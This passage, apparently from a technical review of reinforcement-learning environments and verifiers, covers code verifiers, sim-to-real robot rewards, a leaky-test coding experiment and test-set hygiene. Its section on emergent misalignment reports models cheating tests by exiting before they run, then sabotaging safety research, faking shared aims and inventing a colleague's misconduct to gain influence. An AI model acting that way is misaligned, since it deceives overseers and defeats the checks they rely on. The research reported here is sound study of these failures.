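| Code checks the answer against the puzzle's rules | 75.24% | 14.61% |
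| Code computes an answer to compare with | 74.94% | 14.24% |
| A language model works out an answer in words | 68.83% | 14.33% |

Using code instead of model-written answers added about six points on BBH but almost nothing on BBEH. He et al. argue that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a model can write a verifier for puzzles it cannot solve. But verifiers did only 0.3 points better on BBH than answers computed by code, so most of the benefit seems to come from running code, not from checking answers instead of computing them.

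The variety of environments also mattered. With the total number of puzzles held at about 16,000, training on 400 environments gave 75.2% on BBH, compared with 69.9% for 100 and 71.2% for 25. The score was lower with 100 environments than with 25, which suggests that the choice of environments, or chance, can also shift the result by a point or more.

### From simulation to a real robot

Researchers can test reward code outside the simulator by running the trained policy on a physical robot. *DrEureka* (2024), a successor to Eureka, used a language model to prepare simulated training for a real four-legged robot and a real robot hand. A reward can produce a gait that is fast in simulation but fails on hardware because it relies on jerky movements or the simulator's exact physics.

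DrEureka's prompt included safety instructions, such as keeping the body steady and moving the legs smoothly, because without them the language model's rewards led to fast but unnatural movement in simulation that did not carry over well to the real robot. The system then tested the trained policy under different physical conditions, such as higher or lower friction, to find the range in which it still worked. The language model used these results to choose how much to randomise the physics in a final round of training, so that the policy could not depend on one setting. The resulting policies were competitive with those trained using human-designed rewards and randomisation.

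### What leaky tests did to coding ability

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* directly measures how much a flawed verifier harms the skill. It used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 extra tests per problem. The researcher trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems, rewarding one with the original tests and the other with the extra tests. The researcher repeated this with five seeds and scored all the models on 292 held-out problems, using extra tests. The main analysis was registered in advance, with 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss.

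The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but models trained with the extra tests finished only 0.20 points ahead on the held-out score, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The experiment could not reliably detect a true gap between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. Training itself improved held-out scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss close to 0.74 points would be a considerable share of that gain.

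In an audit of rewarded answers that failed extra tests, about half contained real bugs. The rest failed for reasons such as faulty tests or invalid inputs. The wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes that the model was already making before training, and they did not become more common during the run. When correct and incorrect programs both pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the incorrect ones. The reward goes entirely to wrong code only when every passing answer in a group is wrong, which happened in 11.9% of groups with at least one pass.

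The average may hide worse performance on some problems. On 47 held-out problems with leaky original tests, the models trained with those tests scored 1.6 points lower. However, five problems account for 60% of this gap, and the analysis was not planned in advance.

### When exploits affect other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model about possible exploits through specially written documents or its prompt. They then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic used for its own models, where it learned to pass tests by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Afterwards, in situations unrelated to passing tests, it also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims.

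This result is compatible with the 0.20-point gap on MBPP, because a policy could keep its coding score while its other behaviour gets worse. The MBPP experiment measured coding ability after rewards for ordinary mistakes, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues measured behaviour outside the training tasks after rewards for deliberate cheating. The MBPP models showed no signs of learning to cheat, and they were not tested for wider misalignment.

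In *Countdown-Code*, a model learned to cheat when only 1% of its training examples contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit and spread it to tasks outside the original domain.

Three of the mitigations that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested worked:

- preventing the model from learning the exploits
- making its safety training more diverse
- telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case.

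The last method, *inoculation prompting*, leaves the exploits in place but stops them from leading to wider misalignment. A likely reason is that the model no longer learns to associate the exploits with breaking rules. Ordinary safety training with chat questions improved the model's behaviour in chats but left misalignment in agentic tasks.

Two replications from 2026 had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) worked with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. All four learned to use exploits described in the prompt, even though the prompt included a request not to use them. Wider misalignment was inconsistent. In one test, a model could invent a rule violation by a human colleague to increase its own influence. One small model did so in 65% of attempts after training, while other models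 showed little change overall.

Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same environments with the exploits disabled. The small model trained with exploits had one of the highest overall misalignment scores in the study, but the matching model trained without them had also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so the effect of the exploits was less clear.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a more consistent effect in a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but models trained in a repaired version of the environment did not. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to cheat, but Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from it in their models.

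Jose and Stastny then tried to replace the inoculation prompt with earlier training on about 56,000 documents that described exploits as acceptable. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 per run compared with their 0.25 to 0.36. Asking a model what it thinks of cheating is therefore a poor substitute for testing how it behaves after training.

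### How a held-out test wears out

A held-out test, like any second fitness measure, stops being independent once its results influence which environments the designer keeps, even if no policy trains on its tasks.

Suppose a designer trains one policy on each of 20 sets of environments and tests each policy on 164 tasks. Every policy has a 40% chance of passing any task. Each score then has a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 scores will be about 47% on average. If the designer selects that set and reports the 47%, the extra seven points are luck, and a new test would give about 40%. A larger test of the same kind would reduce the luck but would still miss any skills its tasks don't cover.

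A test can also influence the environments without anyone comparing final scores. TRACE used failures on τ²-bench to decide what to build, and ReSyn took some of its topics from BBH. J-Zero chose checkpoints by their benchmark scores. These are reasonable ways to improve a system, but they make the benchmark part of the development process.

The designer can divide the tests by purpose, using a development test freely to diagnose weaknesses and a selection test to choose between finished candidates. A final test stays unused until the environments, the training settings and the rule for choosing a checkpoint are fixed. Keeping the final test on a separate server and recording every use makes accidental reuse less likely.

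The final test should contain tasks from other authors, preferably with a different kind of verifier, and not just a random split of one generator's tasks. If wider misalignment is a concern, the test also needs situations unrelated to the training tasks and a comparison model trained without the exploits.

The final test must be large enough to detect the gain the designer hopes for. When two policies each pass about 40% of tasks and their results are independent, detecting a four-point difference at two standard errors takes about 1,200 tasks per policy. Testing both policies on the same tasks usually reduces the number needed, because some tasks are easy or hard for both.

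The designer should also decide in advance which comparison counts and how large a gain would matter, as in the MBPP experiment, which used a limit of 1.5 points. If the final result is disappointing and the designer changes the environments in response, that test has become a development test, and the next version needs a new final test.
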